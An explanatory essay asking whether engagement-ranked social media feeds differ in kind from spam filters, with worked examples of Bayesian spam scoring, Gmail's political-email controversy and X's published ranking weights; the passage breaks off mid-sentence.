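# Do Engagement-Ranked Feeds Differ in Kind from Spam Filters?

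## The question and the terms it turns on

A spam filter is a program that decides what happens to each incoming email. A social media feed is the stream of posts a user sees on opening a platform's app, and most large platforms use software to order that stream by estimating which posts the user will react to. Spam filters and feed-ranking software both sort messages that other people wrote, because there are too many to sort by hand. But feed ranking attracts political attention that spam filtering mostly does not. In September 2026 the Australian government announced a bill that would require platforms to offer every user a choice between an algorithmically personalised feed and one made up of the friends and creators they follow. Penalties could reach 109.2 million Australian dollars, according to AP's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

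A common explanation for why people trust spam filters but are wary of feeds is that a filter applies fixed rules, so people know what to expect from it, while a feed is a black box, and nobody can tell what it will show next. If this is right, the two systems differ in kind and the different treatment makes sense. Otherwise, the wariness either has some other basis or should extend to spam filters too.

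### Three systems

John Levine, who runs a mail server for about a dozen users, describes spam filtering in CircleID's *Spam Filtering and Social Media Moderation Are the Same Thing* (2023) as a mostly automated process that delivers each message, puts it in a spam folder or rejects it. The user gets an inbox without most of the junk, and notices the filter mainly when it lets junk through or treats a wanted message as spam, an error engineers call a false positive.

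A reverse-chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules* points out that this is also an algorithm, though a very simple one. It is the only kind of feed on the decentralised network Mastodon. The article compares it to a newspaper whose front page runs stories in the order reporters filed them. Users can see why each post is where it is, but those who follow more than a handful of accounts will miss things they wanted to read.

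An engagement-ranked feed orders posts mainly by the actions that software predicts each user will take. Engagement means recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. The feed selects from more posts than the user can read. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that before Instagram ranked its feed, people were missing 70 percent of the posts in it, including almost half of those from close connections.

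### The contrast as people draw it

The favourable half of the contrast has a respectable technical version in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on how to audit automated decisions. It describes systems that follow explicit rules written by people. The same input under the same rules gives the same result, so an auditor who has both can reconstruct any decision. The paper describes opacity in such systems as "absent by definition".

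Chris Meserole's Brookings explainer, *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, supports the unfavourable half. Meserole writes that the model behind Facebook's news feed has 12 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a machine-learning system, and concludes that nobody can work out how such a model behaves by examining it. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom work on Instagram's policies, concede that even the developers cannot always predict these systems' exact outputs.

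In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) start from a similar contrast within social media, between reverse-chronological feeds and feeds with complex rankings. Many users remember the days of reverse-chronological feeds as better. Those feeds are trivial to understand, whereas people facing a complex ranking tend to fall back on folk theories, which are informal and often incomplete beliefs about how the algorithm works. They also say that users trust algorithms more when they can predict what the algorithms will do.

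These ideas form a chain. Because people wrote the rules, the system gives the same answer every time, so users can foresee the answer and therefore trust it. Ordinary users seem to reason this way without prompting. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system. One replied that such a system works by rules, and that any one input "should always produce the same output" for that reason. The reply treats following rules, being consistent and being predictable as one idea.

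Not everyone accepts that there is a contrast to explain. Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* simply lists discarding spam alongside TikTok's ranking and Spotify's song choices as ordinary uses of algorithms. Techdirt's *NY Times Gets 230 Wrong Again* argues that filtering and recommending are parts of the same job, because a recommendation algorithm also demotes what a user probably does not want. Its author's own email is readable only because of several such tools, including the spam filter. Levine's title makes a similar claim, but about moderation (the removal of posts that break a platform's rules) rather than the order of a feed. Levine also mentions often changing which patterns the spam filter looks for and which networks it blocks, so the filter still follows rules, but they are hardly fixed.

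### Deterministic, rule-based, opaque, predictable

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The entry *deterministic* on encyclopedia.com adds the machine's initial state to the inputs, which matters for any system with a memory. Suppose a filter delivers a newsletter one week, the user marks it as junk, and the filter diverts an identical copy the week after. The outcome differs because the filter's stored record of the user's choices has changed. It is therefore more useful to call a system deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same complete input and internal state. A user who sees only the email, or only the feed, cannot tell whether a surprising result came from chance or from some part of the input they could not see.

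Reference works sometimes conflate determinism with predictability. FOLDOC's *deterministic* (1995), an entry in an online computing dictionary, first defines the term as describing a system whose course "can be predicted exactly". The philosopher Karl Popper also defined determinism through prediction. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, traces the habit to a passage by Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future. Hoefer concludes that for finite agents, such as humans, determinism and predictability have no logical connection. A deterministic system can be impossible for them to predict, and some things are highly predictable even in a world that is not deterministic.

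A lottery shows the first of these gaps. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, chooses ten voting members of its nominations committee at random each year from eligible volunteers. In *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, Eastlake (2004) described a way to do this that anyone can check. The organisers publish a numbered list of the volunteers, the algorithm, and the names of a few future public lotteries. Once the lotteries have run, anyone can join the winning numbers into one string and feed it to a hash function, a published procedure that turns any text into a large number with no visible pattern. They divide that number by the number of volunteers, and the remainder plus one is the list position of the first person chosen. For each later choice, they change a counter attached to the string, hash it again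 and divide by the number of volunteers left.

In Eastlake's worked example, with 25 names, the first hash picks number 17, Lee, and the second picks number 7, Doc. The procedure is deterministic, so everyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. People wrote every step of it, and none of it is secret. Yet nobody could have named Lee in advance, because the lottery numbers did not exist yet, and someone who had the numbers but no computer could hardly have worked out the answer. A nearly correct list of names would not help either, since Eastlake warns that adding or deleting one name after publication may change every selection.

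A system is rule-based if its behaviour comes from conditions that people wrote. In Meserole's example, a feed shows Nicole the latest post from Dia first if Nicole has liked Dia's posts more than anyone else's. A learned system's behaviour comes instead from parameters that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. A rule-based system is not necessarily deterministic or predictable. The rules of a board game, for instance, may require a player to roll a die. Popowski and colleagues describe a program that sorts texts by counting first-person pronouns. The rule is simple, but readers who see only the sorted texts and do not think of pronouns will be unable to predict which text comes next.

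A system is opaque to a given person when that person cannot understand it, whether because of secrecy, lack of skill or the system's complexity. Popowski and colleagues borrow a standard example from the design literature, the household refrigerator. Most owners could not explain the refrigeration cycle, but they do not need to, because they have a mental model, a working idea of how the refrigerator behaves, that is good enough to predict what the dial will do. The same holds for some learned systems. The inner workings of a neural network that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs are unreadable, but if the network is accurate, nearly anyone can predict its answer for a given picture.

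Legislators have used "opaque" in another sense. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* explains that the US Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill that did not become law in the Congress that considered it, defined an algorithm as "opaque" if it drew on a user's history, location and engagement data, and contrasted it with an "input-transparent" one. This definition covers the data a system uses, but not whether anyone can understand the result.

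Last, a system is predictable to a person who can correctly anticipate its output from what they know. Schuff and colleagues distinguish two sources of unpredictability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough, so more observation reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself and remains however much one observes, as with the throw of a die. They also found that people can misjudge how well they predict a system. When the researchers added random noise to a program that labels sentences as positive or negative, people predicted its answers less well but rated it no less predictable. A user's report that spam filters are predictable and feeds are not is therefore mainly evidence about the user's impression.

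Predictability also depends on the question. It is easier to predict whether an email will land in the inbox or the spam folder than to predict which of several hundred posts will come first in a feed. Someone who can't predict the first post may still know that tomorrow's feed will be full of football. A fair comparison has to use questions of similar difficulty about both systems.

### What a difference in kind would take

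Spam filters and engagement-ranked feeds differ in kind only if one class has a property that the other lacks, and that property explains why people trust the two differently or why one does harm that the other does not. Any other difference is one of degree.

A difference in kind must both separate the two classes cleanly and explain something about them. Spam filters handle email and feeds handle posts, which separates them cleanly but explains nothing. The number of parameters might explain a good deal about who can understand which systems, but it rises by steps from small to enormous, so any dividing line would be a choice. Differences of degree can still be large, and good laws, such as speed limits, often rest on them.

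Trust and harm may also need separate explanations. People might distrust feeds because they cannot predict what they will be shown, while any harm has a different cause. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes one harm that arises when people who post learn which messages the ranking favors, which gradually changes the supply of information available to everyone. This could happen even if the feed were perfectly predictable, and posters who could predict the ranking better might adapt to it faster.

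Five properties are serious candidates:

- Determinism. Spam filters would have to give the same output for the same complete input and state, and feeds would have to fail to, for instance because they mix in random choices.
- Human-written rules. Every spam filter would have to run on conditions that people wrote, and every engagement-ranked feed on fitted parameters. Spam filters that learn from examples are the obvious cases to check, along with feeds that use hand-written rules like the one about Nicole and Dia.
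- Opacity. Some relevant group, whether users, outside experts or the engineers themselves, would have to be able to understand filters and be unable to understand feeds. The answer could differ from group to group.
- Predictability to users. People would have to anticipate correctly what a filter will do with a message and be unable to do the same for a feed's treatment of a post. Introspection cannot settle this one; it takes experiments.
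- Objective, meaning the quantity that a system's builders train or tune it to increase. On the usual description, a filter aims to separate wanted from unwanted mail and a feed aims to raise engagement. Arcamona and colleagues dispute the second part, pointing to user surveys and to content that Instagram declines to recommend however much engagement it attracts. Unlike the other four candidates, this one does not depend on how either system computes its answer or on who can follow the computation. A filter and a feed could run on the same kind of learned model, equally opaque and equally hard to foresee, and still differ in what their builders made them to do.

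## How spam filters decide

Suppose the secretary of a running club emails its 200 members: "Come to Thursday's meeting and congratulate our raffle winner." One member uses Gmail. Before the message reaches that member, software checks who sent it, scores its contents and compares the result with a threshold. If the message fails, it goes to the spam folder, where the member can still find it, or the server refuses it outright. Some of these steps follow fixed rules, and others are learned from data.

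### Checking the sender

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email, so the receiving server checks whether the message really comes from the domain in that address (the part after the @ sign). With SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key the owner has published. The owner can also publish a DMARC record stating what they want other servers to do with mail that fails these checks. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require everyone who sends mail to Gmail accounts to set up SPF or DKIM.

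These are rules in the ordinary sense, and a sender can find out in advance whether a message will pass. But a pass proves only where the mail came from, since a spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, failing DMARC is "one of several factors" that determine whether Gmail delivers a message, diverts it or rejects it.

The sender's record also matters. Google publishes requirements for bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who does this once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and their marketing emails must let people unsubscribe with one click. They should also keep their spam rate, the share of messages that recipients report as spam, below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent,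 which is 30 complaints for a shop that mails 10,000 people.

When a sender's complaint rate crosses the 0.3 percent ceiling, Google withdraws its help with delivery problems, which it calls mitigation, until the rate has stayed below 0.3 percent for seven days in a row. It does not automatically block the sender. Complaints also make delivery to the inbox gradually less likely, starting from rates of about 0.1 percent. The ceiling is public and exact, but a shop cannot tell from its own newsletter whether it will stay under it, because that depends on how many recipients report the newsletter as spam. Google also does not publish a formula for how those complaints determine what happens to the next message.

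### Adding up points

SpamAssassin, free software that mail providers can install on their own servers, is the filter closest to what most people imagine. People write its rules, and each rule has a score. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the program tests an email against the rules, adds up the scores of those that match and declares the email spam if the total reaches a threshold, which is 5 by default. The manual that Ubuntu distributes with version 4.0.2 still gives that figure, with a warning that it is "quite aggressive".

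An older manual, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, includes sample rules. One matches a sender's address that mixes numbers with letters, and another matches a claim that the message complies with a particular US Senate bill. A rule named A_HREF_TO_REMOVE adds 2 points. If the running club's email matched rules worth 2, 1.5 and 1 points, it would score 4.5, half a point short of being marked as spam, and go to the inbox.

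Anyone with the rules and scores could do this sum on paper, but the secretary has neither and probably wouldn't guess that an address beginning "5k2026club" might count against the club.

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) asked how many points an email should get for containing the word "sex", and argued that neither the user nor the filter's developer knows what a point in such spam scores means. Graham had spent six months writing rules before giving up on them. The early ones worked well. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7 percent of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly caught 1.2 percent of the wanted mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and each time Graham made the rules stricter, they produced more false positives.

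### Counting words

The alternative was to have a program build the filter automatically from examples. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a way to do this using probabilities. It also took into account that one kind of error can be worse than the other. If losing a wanted email is nine times as bad as seeing a piece of spam, the filter should divert a message only if the odds that it is spam are better than nine to one, or a probability above 90 percent.

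Graham's filter used the same threshold. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones, including words in the hidden headers and formatting code. From these counts it calculated the probability that an email containing each word was spam. When a new email arrived, the filter combined the probabilities of the fifteen words in it that were furthest from 50 percent.

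The club's email shows how the combining works, if we keep to two words. Say that "winner" appears in 20 percent of the member's spam and 1 percent of their wanted mail, so that it is 20 times as common in spam. "Meeting" appears in 2 percent of the spam and 20 percent of the wanted mail, a ratio of 0.1. Say also that half of the member's incoming mail is spam, so that the odds are even before the filter looks at any words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then says to multiply:

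odds of spam = 1 × 20 × 0.1 = 2

probability of spam = 2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 67%

The email is more likely spam than not, but 67 percent is below the 90 percent threshold, so the filter sends it to the inbox. Engineers call this method naive Bayes because it multiplies the ratios as if each word appeared independently of the others. But an email that contains "raffle" is more likely to contain "winner" too, so a filter that counts both words counts some of the evidence twice.

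Another member of the club is a freelancer who rarely gets mail about meetings. The word "meeting" appears in 2 percent of this member's wanted mail, the same as in spam, so its ratio is 1 and it no longer counts in the email's favour. The odds become 20 to 1 and the probability 95 percent, and the email goes to the spam folder. A third member helps to run the raffle, and 10 percent of that member's wanted mail contains "winner". The ratio for "winner" falls from 20 to 2, so the odds are 0.2 to 1 and the probability is 17 percent. All three members received the same email and use the same program with the same threshold.

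Graham wanted each user to have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that the filter could build a table of probabilities from that user's own choices. Graham often received email about the programming language Lisp and had never seen spam that mentioned it, so the filter counted the word "Lisp" as strong evidence that an email was legitimate. The same mechanism mistakenly let one advertisement through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of Graham's friend Morris. Graham thought it would probably not have got past the filter of someone who did not specialise in programming languages and have a friend called Morris. A sender would need to know what else was in the recipient's mailbox to predict such a filter's decision.

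People still made many of the choices. After some trial and error, Graham doubled every count from the wanted pile to protect wanted mail. In the example above, this would halve both ratios, to 10 and 0.05, and lower the first member's result from 67 percent to 33. Graham also chose the number of words and the probability of 40 percent for a word that the filter had never seen. But nobody chose the word probabilities, and some were surprising. "ff0000", the code for bright red text on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

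Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives. He tested it on his own mail in 2002, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would have worked for anyone else. He could look up any word and find the estimated probability that an email containing it was spam, such as 97 percent for "sex". In that respect, a learned filter of this kind is easier to understand than SpamAssassin's list of hand-written rules with arbitrary scores.

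SpamAssassin later adopted the same technique. Egressif's *Spam filtering*, a reference page for the mail industry, reproduces a report that the program attached to one email, which scored 7.3 against a threshold of 5. One contributing test, BAYES_99, matches when a trained word-counting filter estimates at least a 99 percent probability that the message is spam. Other tests can subtract points, for instance when the sender's DKIM signature is valid. The total is still a sum of scores that people can read, but one of those scores depends on a filter fitted to data.

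### Gmail's neural filters

Spammers soon found a weakness in filters that count words. If a spammer replaces a letter in "winner" with a lookalike from another alphabet, the filter has no record of the resulting word and treats it as fairly innocent. Graham's solution was to keep training the filter. Once users had marked a few such messages as spam, the odd spelling would become stronger evidence of spam than the normal one, because legitimate senders hardly ever use it. But spammers can keep creating new spellings, and the filter has no data on a spelling when it first appears.

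Google (2023) described its response, a component called RETVec that turns text into numbers for a classifier. Google designed it to cope with typing errors and deliberate tricks, including lookalike letters, invisible characters and irrelevant words that spammers add to dilute the evidence. RETVec feeds a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The effect of a word in such a network depends on the words around it, so nobody can look up the weight of "winner" as Graham could.

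RETVec replaced an older component of the same sort in Gmail's classifier, so the classifier was already a learned system. Google reported that the change raised the spam detection rate by 38 percent, cut the false positive rate by 19.4 percent and reduced the model's use of Google's specialised chips by 83 percent. These percentages are relative to the old version's figures, so if Gmail had previously diverted ten in every 10,000 wanted emails, it would now divert about eight. Google's announcement does not include the starting rate.

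Google added a larger model alongside it within about a year. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), Google trained a large language model on phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), malware and spam. Google credited this model with blocking 20 percent more spam than before and with reviewing 1,000 times as many user-reported messages each day. The volume of reports shows how much of the system's input comes from users. A person writing rules at Google could not read all those reports, let alone write a rule for each trick they reveal.

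### The dispute over political email

In 2020 four computer scientists at North Carolina State University tested the spam filters of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo using mail from that year's US election campaigns. For the study, published as *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), they opened 102 new accounts, 34 with each service, and signed them up for mail from both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Between July and November the accounts received 318,108 emails. None of the three companies had disclosed which features its filter used. This secrecy hinders spammers, but it also meant the researchers could only observe the filters' inputs and outputs.

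The researchers left 22 accounts at each service untouched. In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of emails from Republican candidates to spam, compared with 8.2 percent of those from Democrats. Outlook sent most emails from both parties to spam, but more from Democrats (95.8 percent) than from Republicans (75.4 percent). Yahoo also sent more Democratic emails to spam, by 14.2 percentage points. The results were fairly consistent across the accounts at each service, and the age, sex and ethnicity assigned to each account made no difference.

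To test whether Republican emails simply looked more like spam, the researchers paired emails from the two parties with similar features, such as length, number of links and use of capital letters, and separately paired emails on similar topics. In every comparison Gmail's gap stayed above 40 percentage points. This rules out some explanations based on content, but the pairing did not account for the sender's reputation. The researchers left out the sending server's address, reasoning that both parties mostly used large marketing firms whose servers a filter would be unlikely to penalise. They also had no access to individual campaigns' complaint rates, which a filter like Gmail's could well have used.

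In a second experiment they acted like users, with four accounts at each service for each kind of behaviour. Opening every email had almost no effect. Moving emails between folders had a large effect at Gmail:

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
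| Moved everything in spam to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.34% |

A few corrections retrained Gmail's filter, but Outlook's and Yahoo's hardly responded when the researchers moved mail out of the spam folder, so a user who expected them to work like Gmail's would have been wrong.

Iqbal and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to think the companies created the gaps on purpose. They suggested that the filters might have learned a pattern from voters who marked certain campaign emails as spam, and then applied it to everyone else. This would explain how accounts with no history could show such a large gap. It would also mean that how a filter treats one person's mail depends on what other people have done with theirs.

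Republican organisations read the study differently, and in 2022 three party committees cited it in a complaint to the FEC, the US campaign finance regulator, which later dismissed the case. That October the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google. According to Fortune (2022), its chairwoman accused Google of sending crucial end-of-month emails to spam for ten months in a row. Google replied that it does not filter by political affiliation. The audit offers one possible explanation that involves no malice. In weeks when a party's candidates sent more mail, Gmail tended to send a larger share of it to spam, and fundraisers often send more as a monthly deadline approaches.

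The suit failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes the trial judge, who called the RNC's claims "pure speculation". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2026. Law professor Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, notes that the researchers had objected to how the RNC used their study. Goldman adds that every spam filter is biased, since its purpose is to treat some mail worse than other mail. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which is about whether a filter treats similar mail alike.

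In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to the head of Google's parent company. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he cited press reports that Gmail was flagging Republican fundraising emails while letting through similar Democratic ones. He warned that partisan filtering could count as an unfair or deceptive practice and lead to an investigation. The letter included no tests by the FTC itself. In a 2025 statement quoted by Townhall (2026), Google said that its filters use signals such as whether users mark an email as spam, and that they apply equally to all senders.

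Townhall, a conservative outlet, argues that a later test by a group called Inbox.GOP refutes this because the group's accounts open and click on mail from both parties alike. But that doesn't remove the effect of other users' reports, and Iqbal and colleagues had already found that opening emails changes little.

Krebs (2025) reported another explanation from specialists who track spam. In their view, filters blocked more mail from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, because it used spammier methods than ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. One sign was that emails with WinRed links hit spam traps, addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail, about four times as often as ActBlue's. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, an opinion piece critical of Google, repeats Krebs's figure.

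Bad sending habits may not be the full explanation, however. Barrabi (2026), in the New York Post article *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that Google stopped using a popular spam blacklist in September 2025 because it was wrongly flagging emails. In a study described in the article, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that filtering at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo had cost Republicans $117 million over two periods that year. This comes to more than $800 for each of the 142,126 first-time donations they counted as lost, so the total depends heavily on what those donors would have given. The blacklist is more useful for understanding filters, because a single wrong entry can divert a great deal of mail, whatever the message contains and however well the rest of the filter works.

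Google has since given political senders a way around Gmail's spam filters. Under a programme that began in September 2026, candidates and committees can become verified senders if they register with an election authority and pass identity checks (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Their spam rate must stay below 0.3 percent, averaged over 14 days (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*). Senders who break the conditions can be put back under normal filtering. The spam limit is much stricter than in Google's 2022–2023 trial, when senders broke the rule if users marked more than 5 percent of a day's emails as spam (Lantz, 2022, *Gmail Political Pilot Program*).

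Accounts differ on what a verified sender gains. Greenwood and Horne both describe verification as a way around the usual filter. Cocito (2026), writing for a company that sends email for Democratic campaigns, denies this. *Gmail Verified Sender Program* tells the company's clients that Google will still evaluate their reputation and that their email is not guaranteed to reach the inbox. On either account, Google has added a written rule for one class of senders to a filter that otherwise relies heavily on learned models, and whether a sender complies with that rule depends on what recipients report.

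During the RNC's appeal, a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that filed a brief against the RNC, described spam filtering as "dynamic, probabilistic". That describes Gmail's filter much more accurately than calling it a fixed list of rules would. Modern filters still use written rules, especially to check senders, but they no longer rely on rules alone.

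## How engagement-ranked feeds decide

Suppose a member of the running club opens X, formerly Twitter, in the morning. Overnight, the accounts this member follows have posted a few hundred times, and strangers have posted millions of times. The member will look at perhaps thirty posts before leaving for work. A spam filter takes one email and puts it in one of two or three places. Feed software has to pick a few dozen posts from the millions available and put them in order while the member waits.

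Platforms keep many details secret, but they build these systems in much the same way. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, reconstructs the method from company blogs, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation software first removes posts that break the platform's policies, or marks them for a lower ranking. A step called candidate generation then cuts the remaining posts to about 500. On a service built around following people, the candidates are mostly posts those people have written since the user's last visit. On a service that recommends strangers' posts, a small model that needs little compute often selects the candidates, and engineers may train it to imitate the larger model that ranks them.

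For each candidate, the larger model estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula combines these estimates into one score per post, and the software sorts the posts by score. Because the software scores each post separately, five posts about the same scandal could take the top five places, so a re-ranking step breaks up such runs. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts by the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in any stretch of recommendations. The user then sees the top posts, often interspersed with ads that a separate system has chosen.

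The app logs what the user does with each post, and engineers use the logs to retrain the prediction models, so a feed's behaviour can change even when nobody rewrites its code. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, platforms rely on these logs because a like, or the lack of one, is recorded almost at once for every post on the screen. A company may care about advertising revenue or whether users keep coming back, but it has no good way to trace those results to the decision to show one person one post.

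### The value model

Thorburn and colleagues call the formula that produces the score a value model. At its core is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over every action the model predicts

The probabilities come from a model that engineers train to predict accurately what users will do. The platform weights each action by how much it wants that action to count, and gives negative weights to actions that signal displeasure.

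The weights Twitter published in 2023 are still a good example, although X has since replaced the system that used them and, according to Social Media Today, never kept the 2023 code up to date. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces the weights from documentation Twitter released in April 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, and a report to the moderators had −369.

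Suppose either of two posts could appear first in the club member's feed. Post A is a clubmate's photo of the sunrise. In Post B, a running coach says stretching is a waste of time. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are Twitter's.

| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Points for A | Probability for B | Points for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
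| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.04 | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0001 | −0.037 | 0.0005 | −0.185 |
| Score | | | 0.22 | | 0.74 |

Post B easily outscores A, although the member is five times as likely to like A and five times as likely to report B. Replies decide the result, and this formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. But if the chance that the member reports B rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, B's score would fall to 0.19, below A's.

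These weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports it has already received. When X published a new set in August 2026, with 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, some users made the common mistake of concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the release, describes how X's developers added a correction to the code the next day to explain this. Viewers are on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score noticeably. For Post A, the model predicts that a like is exactly a thousand times as likely as a report, yet their contributions to the score are similar in size, at 0.050 and −0.037.

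Weights change often. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a redesign that makes the like button bigger. More people then press it, so a like is weaker evidence of how much someone valued the post, and the platform may lower its weight. Twitter changed its published file once soon after releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Some companies' weights are also partly learned. Google and LinkedIn, among others, have let an algorithm choose weights to raise a single overall figure, such as the share of users who return.

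Value models also contain terms unrelated to predicted engagement. For example, a platform may subtract points from a post that its moderation software rates as likely to be low-quality news. Twitter's 2023 code contained a written rule, as explicit as any in SpamAssassin, that favoured paying subscribers. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a subscription could double the score of a user's posts among non-followers and quadruple it among followers.

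### X's system in 2026

X published the code of its current feed in stages, starting in January 2026. In the notes to the May version, X (2026) describes two sources of candidate posts. The first, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. This is much like the first step of a reverse-chronological feed, and a person with a list of accounts could do it by hand.

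The second source, Phoenix, searches for promising posts by strangers. One neural network turns the user's features and past actions into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total means a good match. If the lists had only two numbers, the club member's might be (0.9, 0.1), that of a post about marathon training (0.8, 0.2) and that of a post about baking (0.1, 0.9). The marathon post would then get 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the baking post would get 0.18. Even the small demonstration model that X released uses lists of 256 numbers. Training sets their values, so an entry may not stand for a recognizable trait such as "likes running".

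Posts from both sources go to one ranking model, a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, an AI model made by its sister company xAI. Its input includes a record of what the user has liked, replied to, shared and so on. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions. X's May notes list fifteen, four of them negative: marking the post as uninteresting, muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August version of the code, counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

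A transformer normally lets each part of its input affect how it processes the other parts. X blocks this between candidate posts, so the predictions for each post can depend on the user's history but not on the other posts being ranked. The coach's post therefore gets the same predictions whatever posts it is ranked against. X says that this makes scores consistent and lets the system store them. According to JOPR, the system keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed within that time may get much the same posts without the model running again. A spam filter also typically scores each message independently of the others.

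The value model is still a weighted sum. Antipov lists the weights from August: 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quotation, 4 for following the author and 20 for copying the post's link, which people do to share it outside X. Marking a post as uninteresting has a weight of −43.2. With the new weights for likes, replies and reports, the sunrise post above scores 0.077 and the coach post 0.093. These scores leave out replies that the author answers, because Antipov gives no weight for them. The coach post still ranks higher, but by much less. The platform changed the weights, while the model's predictions about the club member stayed the same.

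X is also changing the predictions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Musk, X's owner, outlined new models that should better predict how long people look at posts and which posts they read to the end. The August weights gave viewing time a modest role. JOPR found a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 predicted seconds of viewing would add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

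### The written rules that remain

X says in its notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, along with most heuristics. Musk has gone further and described the feed as "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. If that were true, the feed would have no human-written rules and would differ clearly from most spam filters, which still use some.

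A feature here is an input that engineers define for a model, such as how many of an author's posts the user has liked this month. The rule that put Dia's latest post at the top of Nicole's feed depends on such a feature. X's older system used hundreds of them, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The new ranking model works from the user's sequence of actions, and training determines which patterns in that sequence matter. So X's statement is reasonable as a description of how the model estimates relevance, and X limits it to that later in the same notes, but it would be wrong as a description of the whole feed.

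Before the model scores anything, ten filters remove posts, including duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors and posts that contain a word the user has muted. If the club member mutes "marathon", they can confidently predict that the software will remove posts with that word. Graham's early spam filter looked for the word "click" in the same way. Antipov gives the age limit for posts as 48 hours, while JOPR found different limits for different sources.

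More rules apply after scoring. One of them stops a prolific author from filling the feed by multiplying the score of each further post by a smaller number. The settings that Antipov and JOPR report fit this formula, where n is 1 for the author's first post in the ranking, 2 for the second and so on:

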